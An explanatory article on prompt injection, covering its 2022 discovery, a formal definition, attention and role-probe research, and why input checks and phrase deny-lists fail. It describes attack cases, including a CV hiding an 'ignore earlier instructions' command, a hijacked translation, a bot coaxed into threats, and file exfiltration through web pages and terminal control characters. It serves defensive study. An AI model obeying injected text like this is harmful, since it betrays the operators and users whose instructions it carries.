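# Prompt injection: how text in the input steers a language model's response

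## What is prompt injection?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker adds ordinary language to the text the model reads, and the model then acts against the instructions of the software's developer or user. The attacker needs no access to the model's code, and in many recorded cases a single English sentence was enough.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C gives the example of a recruitment system that passes each candidate's CV to a language model, with the instruction to score whether it meets the company's requirements. One candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV for the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, the candidate goes through regardless of what the rest of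 the CV contains, and the recruiter sees a favourable result with no sign of what caused it.

### What the model reads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks a token, usually one of the more probable ones, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. An answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred of these steps. The sequence the model processes at each step is called its context. The probabilities it computes depend only on the context and on the model's parameters, which were set during training.

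A model trained only to predict text continues a request as a document might, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, a further round of training on requests paired with good responses. After this training, the most likely continuation of a request is text that carries it out, so a developer can now build a CV scorer by describing the job in English.

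The description goes into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. In the recruiter's case, it would contain the company's requirements and how to score a CV against them. The recruiter then types a message asking for a score. The CV itself may arrive as a tool result, the text returned when the model calls another program to, say, open a file or search the web. The application has to join all of this into one sequence before the model can produce any output.

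In 2022 developers joined their instructions and the user's text by hand. The software developer Simon Willison (2022) showed in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* how to make a translation service by adding the user's text to the end of a fixed request for a translation. Chat models now take separate messages, and the software puts role tags between them to mark whether a stretch of text comes from the system, the user, the model or a tool. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the company's description of how its models should behave, the application always sets the role and the model never generates it. A job candidate therefore cannot choose how the application labels the CV. But the tags are also tokens, and the model reads them in the same sequence as everything else.

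Companies also rank the sources by authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that gives every instruction a level of authority so that the model can settle conflicts between OpenAI, developers and users. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, combines the published rankings of several vendors. In its summary, the developer's prompt ranks above the user's message, while web pages, tool outputs, retrieved documents and uploaded files have no authority. Under that ranking, the model should not treat the sentence in the CV as an instruction to follow.

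The ranking describes how a model should behave, but training gets the model to follow it only some of the time. An operating system, by contrast, enforces file permissions whatever the files contain. David C's definition centres on this lack of enforcement. It says prompt injection arises when developers join their own instructions to untrusted content and then treat the response as if a firm boundary separated the two. The model has no such boundary and only predicts the next token.

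### A formal definition

Damianakis and Psounis write the context as C = (s, u, d), where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is the data: retrieved documents, tool results, web pages, stored memories, and messages from other models. The model should follow s and u and treat d purely as material to work on. An attacker adds injected text x to u or d, written so that the model takes it for an instruction with high authority. The attack succeeds when the model's response R breaks the rules in s or goes against what the user meant by u.

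For the CV, s holds the scoring rules, u is the recruiter's request, d is the document and x is the hidden sentence. Let O be the attacker's objective, here an invitation to interview, and let JUDGE(R, O) be a test of whether the response achieves it. If V is the vocabulary and x is k tokens long, the attacker is looking for the text that comes closest to

sup over x in V^k of Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True]

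where the model produces R from the context with x inserted. The probability is there because the software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same CV may get through on one run and fail on the next. The "sup" (supremum, the least upper bound) means that the attacker is after the best text anyone could write. A defence that stops the average attempt may therefore still be a poor one. Nor can a defender go through the candidates one by one, since Damianakis and Psounis put the number of possible fifty-token texts at around 10^250.

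An injection is direct when the attacker is the user and types the injected text into u. The request in u is then the attacker's own, so the victim is normally the developer, whose rules in s the model breaks. In an indirect injection, which Kai Greshake and colleagues described in 2023, a third party puts the text into d, and the user may be the victim. The candidate with the doctored CV, for example, never logs in to the recruiter's system and doesn't need to know which model it uses.

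It can be hard to separate u from d. Suppose the recruiter copies the CV and pastes it into the chat box. The candidate's sentence is now part of the user's message, but the user did not write it and has probably not noticed it. Damianakis and Psounis list text quoted inside a user message among the sources without authority. This seems right, and it means that who wrote the text matters more than where it appears. A model cannot determine who wrote the text from the message's role tag alone.

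Prompt injection can happen without anyone intending an attack. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a collected series of posts, describes a chatbot that searched the documentation of one of Willison's own programs before answering questions. When it was asked about the meaning of life, the search found nothing relevant and returned the closest match, release notes containing an example command for making a model pretend to be a gerbil. The chatbot replied in the character of a witty gerbil. Willison calls this an accidental indirect injection. The formal definition assumes an adversary, so it would exclude this case, but the instruction reached the model by the same route as the one in the CV.

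### Injection and jailbreaking

Many people use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, a different attack that tries to make a model produce what its safety training has it refuse. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish the two by what the attacker's text overrides. A jailbreak targets restrictions that the model's maker trained into it, while an injection targets instructions that an application or a user has placed in the context, so it requires the context to contain such instructions. Willison makes the same distinction, saying an attack is prompt injection only if it involves joining trusted and untrusted text.

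If a message persuades a customer-support chatbot to recommend a competitor's product, that is an injection but not a jailbreak. It breaks the operator's rules, but recommending a product is harmless, so safety training doesn't prevent it. In the "grandma" exploit, a user asks a model to play a late grandmother who used to read out recipes for napalm. When the model has no system prompt, this request is only a jailbreak, because it overrides only the instructions of the model's maker.

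Some attacks both override a developer's instructions and draw out content that models are trained to refuse. In September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. Its developer had instructed it to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work, which became public when one user got the bot to repeat its instructions. In an exchange recorded by Willison, another user asked the bot to ignore those instructions and threaten the president. It replied that "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". The tweet drew out a threat that safety training now teaches models to refuse, but it only partly overrode the developer's instructions, since the reply still supported remote work.

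The distinction matters to anyone buying protection. Willison points out that a filter trained on known jailbreaks may stop the napalm story but let through an email that asks a personal assistant program to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a stranger. Nothing in the email's wording is objectionable, and the assistant's owner could properly make the same request. Similarly, a hiring manager might routinely ask for someone to be approved for interview, so the sentence in the CV is a problem only because the candidate wrote it.

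The term is still used inconsistently. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard references class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection: the 2025 list of top risks from OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* instead describes the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, and compares the attack to phishing emails. Read strictly, that wording excludes direct injection. Two published success rates for "prompt injection" may therefore cover different kinds of attack.

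### The reports of 2022

Several people found the problem within a few months of each other. On 3 May 2022 Preamble, an AI security company, emailed OpenAI to report that text in GPT-3's input could divert it from a classification task. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) records that OpenAI confirmed receipt within thirty minutes. Preamble kept the report private until 22 September, following the usual practice of giving a vendor time to respond.

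By then, a Tufts University researcher and seven Preamble staff had published *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2022). They wrote forty prompts that each asked a model to classify an item, then added a sentence directing it to give a different, wrong answer. In the GPT-3 example they show, the wrong class had the highest probability, nearly 14 percentage points above the right one. They also tested three smaller models that fill in missing words, and report success rates of 42.5% for one and 67.5% for the other two. However, annotators marked whether the classification had changed in meaning, which is a looser test than whether the model gave the attacker's answer, and these smaller models had no instruction tuning. Their results are therefore better evidence that nearby words shift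 a prediction than that the models were following instructions.

The public learned of the problem mostly from Riley Goodside, who posted examples on Twitter on 11 September 2022. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, credits Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble with first reporting the problem to OpenAI and Goodside with making it public. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a passage into French. The passage contained a request to ignore the directions and give a mocking phrase instead, and GPT-3 did so. Goodside then rewrote the directions to warn that the text might contain tricks and that the model must never obey them, but GPT-3 gave the mocking phrase again.

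The next day Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs part of its input as a command. Willison (2025) later credited the earlier use of the term to the Twitter user @himbodhisattva, who on 13 May 2022, ten days after Preamble's email, had asked about "a prompt-injection attack" on services built on GPT-3. Willison's post spread the term and treated prompt injection as a security flaw in software that people were already building. Four days later, Willison wrote in a follow-up, *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022), that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had no reliable answer to this one.

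In November, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) made the first attempt to measure prompt injection across a range of applications. It used 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications to test goal hijacking, where the attacker tries to make the model print a chosen phrase instead of doing its task, and prompt leaking, where the attacker tries to extract the application's instructions. The best handwritten attacks on the strongest GPT-3 model then available succeeded 58.6% of the time for hijacking and 23.6% for leaking. Hijacking succeeded more often when the phrase was harmless (70%) than when it was violent (49.3%). That fits the distinction between injection and jailbreaking, since a harmless phrase conflicts only with the application's instructions.

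Perez and Ribeiro also compared five models of the GPT-3 family. Hijacking worked 13.8% of the time on the smallest and 58.6% on the most capable. The rise was not steady, since one mid-sized model resisted hijacking better than a smaller one, and five models from a single company are limited evidence for a general rule. Still, the result suggests that a more capable model is not necessarily harder to mislead. The newest of the five was also the best at doing what its input asked, and a hijacking attempt is a request in the input.

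## How can a sentence in the input change what the model does?

A language model predicts each token from its whole context, so the sentence hidden in the CV can change the probability of every word in the verdict. A sentence worded as a command can change those probabilities a lot, even when a role tag marks the sentence as text from a document.

### A worked example

Suppose the recruiter's system prompt tells the model to answer "reject" or "interview" and then give its reasons. For each token i in its vocabulary, the model computes a score z_i, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

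P(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If all other tokens are unlikely enough to ignore, only the difference between the scores for "reject" and "interview" matters. In an invented example, "reject" scores 3 and "interview" scores 1 for a weak CV, which makes rejection exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely. The candidate then adds the hidden sentence, which raises the score for "interview" by 3.

| Context (all figures invented) | Score, "reject" | Score, "interview" | Probability of "reject" | Probability of "interview" |
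|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak CV | 3 | 1 | 88% | 12% |
| Same CV with the hidden sentence | 3 | 4 | 27% | 73% |
| Same CV and sentence, in a model trained to discount commands in documents | 3 | 2 | 73% | 27% |

In the last row, training has reduced the sentence's effect from 3 points to 1. If the software always picks the most probable token, this candidate never gets an interview. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, the candidate still gets an interview in about a quarter of runs.

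A true statement that the candidate holds a licence the job requires might also raise the score for "interview" by 3. The recruiter wants this, since a scorer that ignored the CV would be useless, so the developer cannot simply remove the CV's influence. The model has to use the information in the CV while disregarding any instructions in it, even though both affect the same scores.

The first word also affects the rest of the answer. For a response R made up of tokens r_1, r_2 and so on, and a context C,

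P(R given C) = Π_t P(r_t given C, r_1, …, r_(t−1))

Once the software has written "interview", that word becomes part of the context, so the text that follows is likely to give reasons for an interview. The recruiter may then read a fluent justification for a recommendation that the hidden sentence produced.

### Where the model's attention goes

Information from earlier tokens reaches the point of prediction through an operation called attention. Models of the usual design, the transformer, consist of layers, each with many attention heads, and each head decides how much to draw on every earlier token. As Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, set out, a head computes a query vector q for the last token, plus a key vector and a value vector for every token. With the keys stacked in a matrix K, the values in V, and d the length of each vector, the head computes

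a = softmax(qKᵀ / √d), output = aV

The weights in a add up to 1, so a head that gives more weight to the hidden sentence must give less to everything else, including the recruiter's rules.

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) looked for this trade-off in five open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model an instruction and some data, and measured how much weight the last token of the input placed on the instruction. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, certain attention heads gave the instruction much more weight when the data was clean. When the data contained an injection, those heads shifted weight towards the injected sentence, which Hung and colleagues call the "distraction effect". The kinds of attack that succeeded more often also drew more weight away from the instruction.

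To find the attention heads that put less weight on the original instruction during an attack, the researchers tested thirty sentences, each with and without a simple injected command. A head qualified if its average weight on the instruction for clean inputs, minus four standard deviations, was still higher than its average under attack plus four standard deviations. They then treated a low average weight across these heads as a sign of injection, which also worked well on other sets of short inputs.

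It transferred much less well to agents. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, repeated the measurement on the same five models. They reported the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless input (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The average was 0.97 on short texts but 0.57 on AgentDojo, a test environment where agents carry out tasks such as banking and the injections sit inside tool results. Tool results are long, and the weight on the instruction was about the same with and without an attack. In the smallest model, the weight rose under attack in about 42% of the heads, the opposite of the distraction effect. That exact share is unreliable, because the AgentDojo sample had only 51 cases and the direction was unstable for about a quarter of the heads. But when Kawasaki and Lee trained a classifier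 on agent examples and included heads whose weight moved in either direction, the average AUROC rose to 0.94. Attention in those models did differ under attack, but not in the single pattern Hung and colleagues had described.

Attention also seems to shift more when a model obeys an injection than when it merely receives one. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested two open models released in 2026 on 2,000 attacks each and separated successful attacks from failed ones. The attention measure distinguished successful attacks from harmless inputs with an AUROC of 0.949 on one model and 0.887 on the other. For failed attacks, the figures were 0.691 and 0.636. The prompts explicitly labelled the task and the external content, so the inputs were tidier than those most agents receive.

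These findings are only correlational. A model might attend to a sentence because it is about to obey it, or something earlier in the computation might cause both. Shilov and colleagues tested the effect of changing attention directly. They left the model's existing parameters alone and gave each attention head a set of learned multipliers between 0 and 1, which scale its attention to text from trusted and untrusted sources. The application labels the sources. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, this added 46,080 parameters and reduced the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded from 23.1% to 0.9%. The model still completed its ordinary tasks about as often as before.

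So changing where a model attends changes whether it complies. The result doesn't identify which heads carry an injection in an unmodified model, because the researchers trained all the multipliers together to reduce compliance. In their second model, GPT-OSS-20B, a minority of the trained heads attended more to untrusted text. With only those heads' multipliers switched on, the model flagged 28% of injected emails, up from 11% with all multipliers off. Attending more to an injection may therefore help the model recognise it.

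### Requests in the data

Commands probably have such a strong effect because instruction tuning makes carrying out a request the most probable continuation of it. Attention does not explain this effect, since it lets every kind of text influence the answer. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that developers trained early models to follow instructions but not to choose which ones to follow.

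In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) give an example without an attacker. They told a simulated email assistant to summarise the user's emails and never to act on requests in them. One email, from a colleague about a team-building event, asked the recipient to send back a confirmation. The colleague was addressing a person, but the model called the function for sending email and confirmed.

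They also proposed the first formal measure of how well a model keeps instructions and data apart. Let g(s, d) be the distribution of a model's responses to instructions s and data d, and let x be a probe, a short request unrelated to either. The separation score is

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

where D measures how much two distributions differ, the plus sign joins two texts, and E averages over many combinations of s, d and x. The score compares the model's responses when the probe is in the data with its responses when the probe is in the instructions. A model that simply joined its two inputs would respond identically in both cases and score 0. A model that never carried out requests in the data would respond very differently and score high.

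Nobody can compute this directly, because the set of possible responses is too large and many companies do not disclose their models' probabilities. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that would rarely appear by chance. In one test, the model has to judge the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the passage ends with a probe asking for the name of a group of crows. If the response contains "murder", the model answered the probe. The practical score covers only the cases where the word appears when the probe is in the instructions. It is the share of those cases where the word does not appear when the probe is in the data.

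Zverev and colleagues tested nine models of the time on 9,160 such combinations. Scores ranged from 13.3% for the small model Phi-3-mini to 73.2% for Google's Gemma-2B. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, so it answered about four in five of the planted questions that it also answered when they were given as instructions. The older GPT-3.5 scored higher, at 56.6%, and the less capable model also scored higher in the two other families where they could compare. They suggest that weaker models struggle to do two tasks at once, while stronger ones manage both. This fits Perez and Ribeiro's earlier result for the GPT-3 family. It also means that a high score may reflect a lack of ability, as Gemma-2B answered only 36.7% of the questions even when they were in its instructions.

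The test put the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. Developers train chat models to answer users, so some of the "failures" were the behaviour the developers wanted. The score also depends on the wording of the prompt, not only on the model. GPT-4's score rose to 95.3% with the best of several templates for marking the data, although GPT-4 had also helped to write the test set. *ASIDE* (2025), a later paper on designing models to separate instructions from data, used the same procedure and 9,160 pairs.

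Edelman and colleagues made a similar comparison with models from 2026. They gave each model AgentDojo's malicious tasks twice, once as a request from the user and once inside a tool result, where the text imitated a user's message in wording and format. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the tasks when the user asked and 29.7% when they came from the tool. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 49.8% and 47.8%. The most resistant of the six models, Claude Opus 4.8, complied with 34.8% and 22.0%. The setting favored the attacker, because the researchers let the tool result contain any characters, which a careful application might not. But the results show that a current model may refuse a harmful task because of what it asks while barely distinguishing who asked.

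### How models tell who is speaking

Role tags include special tokens that only the software can insert. If a web page contains the same characters, the software converts them into ordinary text tokens. In principle, a model could therefore identify the source of any passage by finding the last special token before it and reading the role named there. Edelman and colleagues show that a transformer with only two layers could implement this rule.

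Training does not necessarily teach a model a reliable rule for identifying where text came from, because cruder rules give the same answers on ordinary conversations. Short requests nearly always come from users and blocks of structured data from tools, so a model that guesses the source from the content will rarely be wrong. The rules give different answers only when text from one source looks as if it came from another. Unless developers add such cases to the training data, nothing in it favours the reliable rule.

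In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined models' internal activations to find out which rule the models use. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the hidden state, in this case the role of the text. Real conversations make poor training data for this probe because everything tagged as user text also sounds like a user, so the probe might learn the style instead of the tag.

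Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking 250 passages of ordinary text, mostly from the web, and wrapping each one in five role tags: system, user, the model's own reasoning, the model's answer to the user, and tool output. The words were identical in all five versions, so a probe could tell them apart only by the tag's effect on the hidden states. The probe takes the hidden state h_t of a token t and gives a probability for each role, P(role given h_t). A token's "user score" is the probability that it belongs to the user.

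They first applied the probes to a conversation with GPT-OSS-20B about growing tomatoes, which contained a user's questions and the model's reasoning and answers. With the correct tags in place, the reasoning passages averaged 85% as the model's own reasoning, and the user's text scored 3% on the same scale. The reasoning passages still scored 83% after the researchers removed all the tags, which should have left the probe with nothing to detect. When the researchers put the entire conversation inside user tags, the reasoning passages scored 85% as the model's own reasoning and 2% as user text.

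The probe had learned only how tags change hidden states, but it also responded to untagged text, so style must move the hidden states in the same direction as a tag does. When style and tag indicated different roles, style had the larger effect. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion.

The pattern held in a larger test on four models, with users' messages from 200 real conversations. Inside the correct user tags, these messages had average user scores between 84% and almost 100%, depending on the model. When the researchers moved them into tool tags, where a command hidden in a web page would appear, the user scores fell by only 3 to 12 percentage points, to between 76% and 88%. No model's tool score for the text exceeded 20%.

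To connect this with attacks, the researchers ran 1,000 trials in which an agent built on GPT-OSS-20B had to summarise a web page containing a command to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it in 212 ways. Some versions presented the command as coming from the user, some presented it as tool output, and some gave it no particular source. They measured the user score of the command alone. The agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group of trials with the lowest scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest, with a nearly steady rise in between.

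The user score predicted success even among frames that claimed the same role. Ye and colleagues tested this with a regression that controlled for the claimed role, in case frames that name the user are simply more persuasive and the probe merely detects such frames. The coefficient on the user score was 6.01, with a standard error of 1.30, so a rise of ten percentage points in the score multiplied the odds of success by exp(0.601), or about 1.8.

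Position in the context has a similar effect. In GPT-OSS-20B, untagged text at the very start scored close to 100% as system text, and the score fell steadily the later the text appeared. When the researchers placed a real, correctly tagged system prompt a hundred tokens in, it scored about 5%. In a separate set of 160 conflicts between system and user instructions, the balance of system and user scores predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for length alone. Role confusion may therefore also affect direct injection, where the model follows a user's message over the developer's rules.

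### Testing the account

Ye and colleagues present role confusion as the cause of prompt injection in general, but they could study only open models because probing requires access to a model's activations. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The tomato conversation, the 1,000 agent trials and the findings on position all come from GPT-OSS-20B.

The clearest causal result concerns style. Ye and colleagues showed that text imitating a model's own reasoning could make it comply with requests it would normally refuse. When they had another model reword the text to remove the characteristic style but keep the argument, the average success rate across six models fell from 61% to 10%. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's average score for the text as the model's own reasoning also fell, from 79% to 29%. This does not show that the change the probe measured caused the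 change in behaviour, because the rewording may also have made the text less effective in a way the probe does not measure. Settling this would require altering the hidden states directly without changing the text.

Shilov and colleagues came closer to such a test, because their attention multipliers change the model's computation without changing the words. They trained the same kind of role probes on GPT-OSS-20B with and without the multipliers. The unmodified model often failed to represent tool results as tool results, even in harmless tasks. With the multipliers, the probes identified tool results much more easily and gave injected commands lower user scores. The model also resisted attacks better. But the multipliers could have improved role perception and robustness separately, and Shilov and colleagues describe the link between the two as a correlation.

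Models also use cues other than style. Edelman and colleagues put passages from different sources into a conversation and asked models whether a snippet had come from a tool. In one version the content was misleading, and in the other the text was random but surrounded by imitation message boundaries. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong about the misleading content but was often wrong about the text with imitation boundaries, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. Style alone would not predict Gemini's results.

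A small training experiment suggests how models might come to differ. Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer model on artificial conversations, in stages that mimicked the training of a chat model. After the equivalent of instruction tuning, the model identified speakers almost entirely from nearby content. They then trained it to resist misleading content, and it switched to relying on the role words that seemed to begin each message, without distinguishing real boundaries from imitations. The new rule was as unreliable as the old one but failed in different cases. Training a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, against one kind of deception likewise gave it little or no protection against the other.

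A model might also identify the source correctly and obey anyway. Gupta and Tembey report a study of Qwen3-8B by Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 turns in which an agent had met an injection and a probe had registered it. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still took an action that did nothing to guard against it. However, recognising a risk is not quite the same as knowing who wrote the text, and Qwen3-8B is a small model.

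Other measurements of hidden states also separate recognising an injection from following it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study called BASIS, in which a probe detected injections in six models with a perfect AUROC of 1.000. The same probe predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707, while a second probe, trained to predict success, reached 0.953. In Gupta and Tembey's own tests, two detectors designed to find injections or attack-related concepts responded more strongly to failed attacks than to successful ones, possibly because blatant injections are easy both to recognise and to reject. But a probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so perfect detection does not prove that the model recognised the injection.

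Gupta and Tembey also tested an adapted role probe, which measured how much the untrusted text resembled a system prompt. The probe was better at distinguishing successful attacks from harmless inputs than at distinguishing failed attacks from harmless inputs, with scores of 0.822 and 0.631 on one model and 0.802 and 0.757 on the other. This independently supports a link between perceived role and obedience, though the difference on the second model is small.

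For attacks that impersonate the user, misidentification is the better explanation. Edelman and colleagues asked models who had sent each part of a tool result, and the models named the wrong source only for injections that had fooled them. However, the researchers had designed those injections to cause this mistake. The request about the crows in the earlier test did not impersonate anyone, and GPT-4 answered it after correctly giving the sentiment of the passage. It may not have treated the two requests as conflicting, in which case a ranking of sources would not have applied. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on the detector they built from role probes, which can catch impersonation but not injections that work without it.

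## Why does checking an input's structure and type not stop it?

Developers have long protected programs from untrusted text by checking that it has the expected form and by keeping it separate from the program's own commands. Separation completely prevents SQL injection, the attack prompt injection is named after, because the database can fix the command before it processes the text. A language model has no stage that fixes what it will do before it processes the input, and checking the input's form does not add one.

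### SQL injection and its cure

SQL is the language in which programs give commands to most databases. Suppose the recruiter's software keeps its applicants in a database and has a box for searching by name. To look up Susan, the program sends the database a line of text:

select email from applicants where name = 'Susan'

Before running the command, the database parses the line, which means it works out the structure from SQL's grammar. "Select" is the instruction to retrieve information, "applicants" is the table to take it from, and the words after "where" set a condition. The quotation marks show where the value begins and ends.

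A vulnerable program builds this line by joining the text before the name, whatever the visitor typed, and a closing quotation mark. If the visitor types O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the value after the O, and the database reports an error because the rest is not valid SQL. An attacker can exploit this by typing a quotation mark to end the value and then a new command, such as one that deletes the table. The database reads the line as two commands and, if its settings allow several at once, runs both.

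The cure is a parameterised query, also called a prepared statement. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the name should go:

select email from applicants where name = ?

The database parses this line before it receives any name. The program then supplies the visitor's text separately, and the database compares all of it, including any quotation marks, with the names in the table. If an attacker types a command, the database looks for an applicant whose name is that command and finds none.

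Parsing turns the line into a fixed operation T, and the search returns T(v), where v is what the visitor typed. The result depends on v, as it should, but T is the same whatever the visitor types, so the developer doesn't have to predict what attackers will try. Willison (2025) says parameterised queries protect his systems completely, and he therefore rejects the common argument that no security fix works every time, so a 99% effective defence against prompt injection should be good enough.

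Parameterised queries have limits, though they are well understood. Each protects only its own command, so a malicious name that one query stores safely can still do harm if another part of the program later joins it into a command. Some parts of a query, such as the name of a table, cannot be placeholders. For these, OWASP's *C3* (2018), a guide to secure database access, recommends careful exact-match validation or manual escaping. Exact-match validation compares the text with a list of permitted values and rejects everything else. A parameterised query also doesn't ensure that v is true, so a candidate can still store a false date of birth.

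Developers took years to adopt the fix for SQL injection. David C says SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, although MITRE still ranked it second in its 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. The remaining cases come from code that doesn't use the fix.

### Why a model has no equivalent

When Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, he hoped for the same solution, an interface with one parameter for the instructions and others for the data. A reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already had separate "instruction" and "input" parameters, yet text in the input could still redirect it. In April 2023 Willison added that such "parameterized prompts" looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the language model designs of the time.

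In well-written software, today's role tags keep the CV inside its tool result as reliably as the placeholder holds the visitor's text. But the CV can still mislead the model from there, as Chen, Peng and colleagues note in *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models against injection. The software controls the sequence of tokens but can't control how the model interprets it.

Once the text arrives, a database applies a fixed T to v. A language model computes P(R given s, u, d), the probability of a response given the system prompt, the user's message and the data, and no earlier step turns s and u into an operation that d cannot alter. The model's parameters are the same for every CV, and no candidate can change them. But the job of scoring CVs for this recruiter is described in s, which is also input, rather than in the parameters. In a sense, the model receives only data, some of which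 it treats as instructions.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attribute the problem to grammar. A prepared statement works because a parser can distinguish SQL code from values, whereas natural language has no grammar that would let a parser do the same. Software can find most of the imperatives in English text, but grammar cannot determine which of them the model should obey.

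Escaping, an older protection for databases, fails for the same reason. It puts a special character before every quotation mark in the visitor's text, so that the parser must treat the mark as part of the value. The day after publishing the translation examples, Riley Goodside proposed something similar for GPT-3, which was to put the passage to translate in quotation marks and escape any quotation marks inside it. GPT-3 then translated the command instead of following it. Willison records that Brian Mastenbrook soon got past this format with a passage that appeared to finish one translation and begin another. GPT-3 had only learned that quoted text is usually material to work on, whereas a parser has to follow the rule about escaped quotation marks.

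### Putting the CV through the checks

Imagine that the recruiter's application puts every submission through four checks before the model reads it.

| Check (invented application) | What it rejects | The CV with the hidden sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Length: at most 20,000 characters | Oversized documents | Passes, since the sentence adds fewer than 100 |
| Characters: visible letters, digits and punctuation | Control characters and invisible symbols | Passes, since the sentence is ordinary English |
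| Type: the CV must be text | Numbers, images and programs | Passes |
| Schema: a name, an email address and a CV, with no other fields | Missing, misnamed or additional fields | Passes, since the sentence is inside the CV field |

The candidate may have hidden the sentence from the recruiter by using white text on a white page, but software that extracts the document's text will pass it on like any other line. The application then receives a valid string in a valid field. The sentence affects the model through its meaning, which none of the four checks examines.

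These checks do make some attacks harder. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), which classifies injections by nine properties, describes an attacker who altered a "skill", a file of reusable instructions for an agent, using Unicode characters that a model can read but people cannot see. A character check would reject that file. Restricting what a field accepts prevents more attacks. If the form asks for years of experience and accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 60, a candidate can lie in that field but cannot write a sentence there. A recruiter could replace the entire CV with such fields, but would then have little need for a language model.

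Validation is most useful on the model's output. Suppose the application accepts only "reject" or "interview". It can discard any other answer, or it can prevent one by setting the probability of every other token to zero. The probability of an interview then becomes

P′(interview) = P(interview) / (P(interview) + P(reject))

This restriction stops the hidden sentence from making the scorer print its system prompt or insult the recruiter. It also limits how much a single answer can leak. A choice among k values carries at most log₂ k bits, which is one bit for the two verdicts and about 3.3 bits for a score from 1 to 10. An attacker would need many answers to extract another candidate's address.

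But the check accepts either verdict. The invented example in the previous section assumed that the model would choose one of the two words, and the hidden sentence still made an interview the more likely verdict. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for separating prompts from data, gives the example of a résumé that the model must score from 1 to 10. The injected text asks for a 10, which would pass the check because it is a valid score.

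The same problem arises with amounts and account numbers. In an example from Chang and colleagues, an invoice contains an instruction to report a total of $50 instead of $500. Both are valid amounts. An agent may also call the right payment tool with arguments of the right type and still pay the wrong account. A program could catch these errors by comparing the total with the purchase order, or the account with a list of approved suppliers, but a type check doesn't use information from outside the invoice.

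Output checks can also protect the program that receives the model's answer. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on a command-line assistant whose user asked about one customer in a spreadsheet. Text in a cell made the model collect data from other rows and write it into its answer as control characters. The Mac's terminal program interpreted those characters while displaying the answer and sent the data out in a network request. Removing control characters from the answer would have stopped the data from leaving this way, even though the attack on the model had succeeded.

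### Blocking known phrases

An application could instead search the CV for phrases that attackers are known to use, such as requests to ignore previous instructions. That would catch the sentence in the recruiter's example, but not the same request in different words. David C warns against such deny-lists because there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack.

A ten-word sentence in which each word can be replaced by either of two others has 3^10 = 59,049 versions, even without changing the word order. Willison adds that the attacker can use any human language and doesn't need to know how to program. Chang and colleagues point out that a model may understand a language or an encoding that the filter in front of it does not. The filter has to recognise the request in every form the model could understand, so it would need to understand language about as well as the model does.

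In other software, developers avoid this problem by listing what is allowed. A date field, for example, can accept only dates. Nobody can write such a list for CVs, because a good candidate may describe a career in words that no earlier candidate used. A phrase filter also blocks honest text. It would reject a security specialist's CV that describes research on prompt injection and quotes a well-known example.

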